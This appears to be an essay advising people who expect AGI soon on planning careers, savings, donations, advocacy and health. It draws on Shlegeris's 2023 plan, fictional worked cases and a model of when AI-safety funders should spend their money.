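People can also use flexibility as an excuse never to decide. Rodriguez, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, addresses listeners who are frightened of AI but have the same plans as five years ago. She thinks a point of no return could come within 12 to 18 months, though she allows that there may be more time, and urges them to switch to AI safety now. She would like to spend the next year working normal hours and thinking about a second child, but has decided not to. Her argument is a strong reason to send applications this month, but a much weaker one to resign without an offer.

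### A plan from 2023

In his April 2023 career reflection, *A freshman year during the AI midgame*, Buck Shlegeris, who helps lead Redwood Research, said he had decided to plan as if he had four years before AI development should substantially change his work, and three more before AI transformed the world beyond recognition. He called the first period the midgame, and four years was shorter than his median estimate of its length. Companies in the midgame don't yet expect their models to be transformative, while in the endgame they believe they are building models that will soon be transformative and could take over.

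Shlegeris compared the coming year to the first year of a four-year degree. Each month is about 2 per cent of the total, so it shouldn't be wasted, but there is still time to learn. He planned to spend about 70 per cent of his effort on current research, 20 per cent on learning things with no immediate use, and a little on preparing for the endgame, partly by asking people at AI companies whether his ideas made sense. He had spent much of the previous year exhausted and rushed, and guessed that this had made him less productive.

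The four years end in April 2027. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had met its threshold for roughly doubling the pace of AI progress, so the endgame arguably began a few months early. He had hoped Redwood would develop techniques that companies could adopt without further help, and this happened with AI control. He had also thought it worth becoming an expert in choosing which 0.1 per cent of an AI's decisions people should review, a problem that anyone monitoring thousands of agents now has.

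This is a good record, but Shlegeris ran a research organisation and could change its direction, which most people can't. The part of his plan most useful to others is that he tied changes in his work to a stage of AI development as well as to a date. Once the endgame began, he expected to stop looking for fundamentally new techniques and to work at a company or closely with one, a rule he could keep even if his forecast changed.

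### Writing a plan with dates

Martin, a fictional 41-year-old security engineer at a bank, has a partner, a child and eight months of savings. He writes this plan in December 2026.

| By | What he will have done | What would change the plan |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2027 | Finished an introductory course, talked to ten people who protect or test AI models, and published one small project | If none of them can name a job he might do, he looks at operations or policy instead |
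| End of June 2027 | Applied for eight jobs and asked the bank for unpaid leave | If he gets no interviews, he keeps his job and gives the subject one evening a week |
| End of December 2027 | Worked in AI security for about five months | If nobody is using his work, he returns to the bank |
| End of December 2028 | Decided whether to leave the bank for good | If his savings have fallen below three months' spending, he puts income first |
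| January 2030 | Compared his forecast with events | If people still do most AI research, he plans for at least ten more years |

Most of these observations are about Martin, because in six months he will probably learn more about his own usefulness than about the date of AGI. He also needs one or two about the world. For instance, he could bring each step forward by a quarter if outside evaluators at two companies report that AI now does most of the research without human direction. Requiring two reports makes him less likely to change course because of a forecast that someone soon reverses.

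Martin should decide now what the last row will mean in practice, because by 2030 he may have a new reason to expect AGI in three years. He could commit to taking the longer training he skipped and rebuilding his retirement savings. He should also tell the people he warned that he was wrong about the date.

### Study and career

Martin's first steps resemble advice from Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in May 2026, Todd says people can move into many AI safety roles within a few months. He recommends working through a short reading list and a course, then choosing between organisation-building, communications or policy, and technical research. He advises newcomers to then ask people where they want to work how their skills might help, and what they could do in the next three months to become the best candidate.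 He also advises them to apply widely and produce a piece of work they can show employers.

The question about the next three months is the best test of whether to skip a step. If employers don't mention a master's degree, the year spent earning one is probably wasted. But 80,000 Hours exists to encourage such career moves, so it is worth asking recent applicants how long their search took.

Mid-career people can often keep using most of what they know. 80,000 Hours' *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career* suggests that they first look for the AI safety version of their current job, such as one in marketing, event planning or government. Its author used to write and edit work on religion and medieval history. The article warns that young academics who change subject will probably hurt their chances of an academic post, but tenured professors can start writing about AI and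 keep their jobs.

Todd also asks people to consider when their influence will peak, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*. A senior official can change policy this year, while a new graduate may have far more influence in ten years.

Ingrid has a year left of a mathematics degree. If people can do useful safety work for only three more years, finishing will take up a third of that time. If they can do it for another 20, finishing will take up a twentieth, and she will have the degree for the other 19. If she had three years of study left, she would miss all of the three-year period. So a nearly finished degree is usually worth finishing, especially if a visa or likely employer requires it, while someone at the start of a long degree has more reason to look for alternatives.

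Ingrid can apply for summer research posts without leaving university. If one leads to a job offer that can't wait, she should get the university's written agreement that she can return before she accepts the offer. Some opportunities will remain if she waits. For example, a new institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety aims to employ 30 to 100 of them by September 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*.

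She may also wonder whether any office job will last. Todd argues that a student who could become a consultant shouldn't retrain as a plumber, because the gap in pay is still large and could take a long time to close. He suggests office work that is harder for AI, such as managing people or handling messy practical problems.

Denise, a 48-year-old civil servant, runs emergency planning for a Californian agency. She already knows how officials give urgent orders and check that people follow them, which the state will need if it adopts shutdown powers for AI, and a degree in machine learning would add little. She asks for a six-month transfer to the team preparing the rules, with a right to return to her post. If the legislature has passed nothing by the end of September 2027, she goes back. She gives up little by transferring even if AGI doesn't come until 2045, and if it comes in 2028, she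 will have helped when her experience was most useful.

### Savings

Savings give people time to look for work, or to resign if an employer asks them to do something they think is dangerous. Martin has $32,000 and his family spends $4,000 a month, so they could live for eight months without other income. Cutting their spending to $3,200 would stretch this to ten months, while a new $500 monthly loan repayment would reduce it to about seven. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic advises staying out of debt for the sake of security clearances, but debt also makes it harder to leave a job.

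Some people who expect AGI soon have stopped paying into a pension. A commenter on *No one in my org puts money in their pension* replies that withdrawing money early from American retirement accounts is easier than it seems. *How much money should we be saving for retirement* presents the argument that saving for a distant old age is almost like saving for another person, but also reports that some people who expect AGI soon recommend saving more than usual. People who agree on when AGI will arrive can disagree about saving, partly because nobody knows what money will be worth after it does.

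Letting your job, savings and donations all depend on one forecast is risky. Someone who works for an AI company, holds its shares, invests the rest of their savings in similar companies and plans to donate the profits could lose all three in a single crash. This could happen even if AGI arrives when they expected, since a rival might build it first or a government might restrict its sale.

Mowshowitz's *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) recommends living a fairly normal life, because saving, building a career and having children are still worthwhile in many possible futures. In *Personal AI Planning*, the blogger jefftk describes doing this. He thinks serious changes could come within two to five years and takes this into account in his work on detecting pathogens, but he still saves for retirement and books dance performances a year or more ahead. He admits this makes no sense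 from one point of view. It seems to me a reasonable hedge, because his forecast affects which pathogen research is urgent far more than it affects whether he will want to dance next year.

### Giving now or later

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled how quickly donors should spend. They imagine a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety, spends some each year on research and influence, and invests the rest. Research is the ability to make AGI go well if one has full control over it, and influence is the degree of control over how others develop it. The two combine into a level of preparedness, S. If AGI arrives at time t, the chance of success is

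Q(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S(t) − S₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve, with its midpoint at S₀ and its steepness set by l. Extra preparedness makes little difference at the bottom, a large difference in the middle and little again at the top. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises

U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−dt) dt

p(t) is how likely AGI is to arrive at time t, and d discounts later dates, mainly because another catastrophe might make the work useless before then.

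The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of his estimates. He assumed $4 billion at the start, with growth of 20 per cent a year at first and 8.5 per cent eventually, and set d at 2 per cent. Doubling research spending makes the stock of research grow only 1.23 times as fast. Influence loses half its value in under three years unless the funder renews it. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25 per cent in the easy case, 10 per cent in the medium case and 4 per cent in the hard case.

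The table gives the best average yearly spending between 2022 and 2030, as a share of the funder's money. Two cells contain ranges because Cook and Corlouer give more than one figure.

| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Donors were actually spending at most 3 per cent. The hard case has the highest spending rate for an early AGI date and the lowest for late ones, probably because of the shape of the curve. A funder near the bottom of the curve gains little from modest spending, so it is better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part, but a 2030 date leaves no time for that. The loss from spending too slowly also depends on the date. Compared with spending a constant 4 per cent a year, the best schedule raises U by 39 per cent in the medium case with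 a 2030 date, but by less than 2 per cent in the hard case with a 2050 date.

The best spending rate rises if the funder has more money, if returns diminish less, or if d is higher. A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought 2 per cent was much too high for catastrophes unrelated to AI, and a lower figure would favour slower spending. If funders could spend a tenth of their money during a six-month warning before AGI, U would be 36 per cent higher.

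Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random instead of using single guesses. The best constant rate was 4 to 6 per cent a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8 per cent until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards. These results come from few samples, but they are a better guide than any cell in the table for someone unsure when AGI will arrive. In a simpler model from *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, the best rate is about 3 per cent a year near the median date and never exceeds 5 per cent, even if AGI is expected early. The rate may be lower partly because this model assigns value to money left over after AGI, which Cook and Corlouer's model doesn't.

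Another weakness is that the $4 billion estimate assumed donors in the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work, had $32.3 billion in total. More than half of that was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, and his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed within weeks of publication. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI, so it is little help in judging donations to campaigns for a pause.

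The model's 35 per cent refers to the total, which one household can hardly change, so an individual shouldn't read it as the share of their own savings to give away. A small donor can instead ask whether a recipient could use the money this year for something that large funders won't or can't pay for. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of political candidates and partisan groups that can't accept some kinds of institutional money.

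Elsewhere, money may not be the main shortage. Todd encourages donations, but says METR has about 30 promising projects and enough staff for only one or two a quarter. At that rate, the projects would take about four to eight years, and a donation would speed them up only if METR could find and train more people. In *Grantmaking for AI safety*, 80,000 Hours expects much of the new funding to take years to reach projects because too few people can assess them. Employees of AI companies may soon add much more money. Someone with relevant experience might therefore do more good by assessing grants than by donating.

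### People who keep their jobs

Martin may never get an offer, and many people can't afford to look for one. In November 2026, 80,000 Hours published a list of seven projects for such people, including talking frankly to friends and colleagues, posting their views online, correcting common mistakes about AI and contacting elected representatives. In its most detailed advice, on contacting representatives, 80,000 Hours recommends that constituents write in their own words, give their address, explain how the issue affects them and make one specific request. They can write again about every six months.

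According to 80,000 Hours, over 90 per cent of congressional staff surveyed said that a visit or personal email would help sway an undecided member. The surveys show what staff believe, not how members later voted, and many members have already decided. But most offices hear from almost nobody on most subjects, so ten thoughtful letters may stand out. *I consider myself a middle of the road person on AI* describes a 30-minute meeting with a local congresswoman and advises people to ask for one without weeks of planning, and to try state representatives if federal ones are hard to reach.

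Small acts are more likely to have an effect together if someone counts them. *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers* describes how the campaign group ControlAI began meeting parliamentarians in September 2024 and asking each to support a public statement about the risk of extinction. A politician who is privately worried can then see which colleagues agree. Astral Codex Ten mentions a planned march on Washington that will go ahead only if 100,000 people sign up, so signing up takes little effort and carries no risk of marching almost alone.

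Other efforts may add very little. Someone who posts every day to followers who already agree probably changes few minds, and politicians have reason to ignore even widespread concern about AI because voters rank it low among their priorities. Astral Codex Ten calls its own list of actions for ordinary people "boring boilerplate" and says it is still looking for a good answer. It is reasonable to spend a few hours on a letter and some honest conversations in case they help, but no one need feel guilty about spending other evenings with family.

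### Health and relationships

Overwork can reduce how much a person gets done, even if AGI arrives fairly soon. Suppose one person works 60 hours a week, burns out after nine months and needs six months to recover, while another works 45 hours a week throughout. After 15 months, the first has worked about 2,340 hours and the second about 2,925. The first would be ahead only if the work ended within about a year. A short sprint therefore makes sense for a fixed event, such as a vote or a model release, but not for an AGI date that might move by years.

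Tired people also make worse decisions, and friends and partners are often the first to notice. Martin and his partner should agree beforehand how many months they can live on less money and which evenings he keeps free. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, one person describes still saving for retirement while spending more on everyday life, moving into AI work and holding more parties with loved ones, which are worth holding whenever AGI arrives.

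Decisions about children need separate thought because waiting is not always reversible. A couple aged 30 can probably postpone a child for a year without losing the chance, but a couple aged 42 may not be able to. Rodriguez's choice to devote 2027 to her work could be right for her but a serious mistake for someone older who shares her forecast.

Following every new forecast can be exhausting. Martin has already set dates to review his plan, so between them he can skip most of the arguments about timelines and work on the project due in March.
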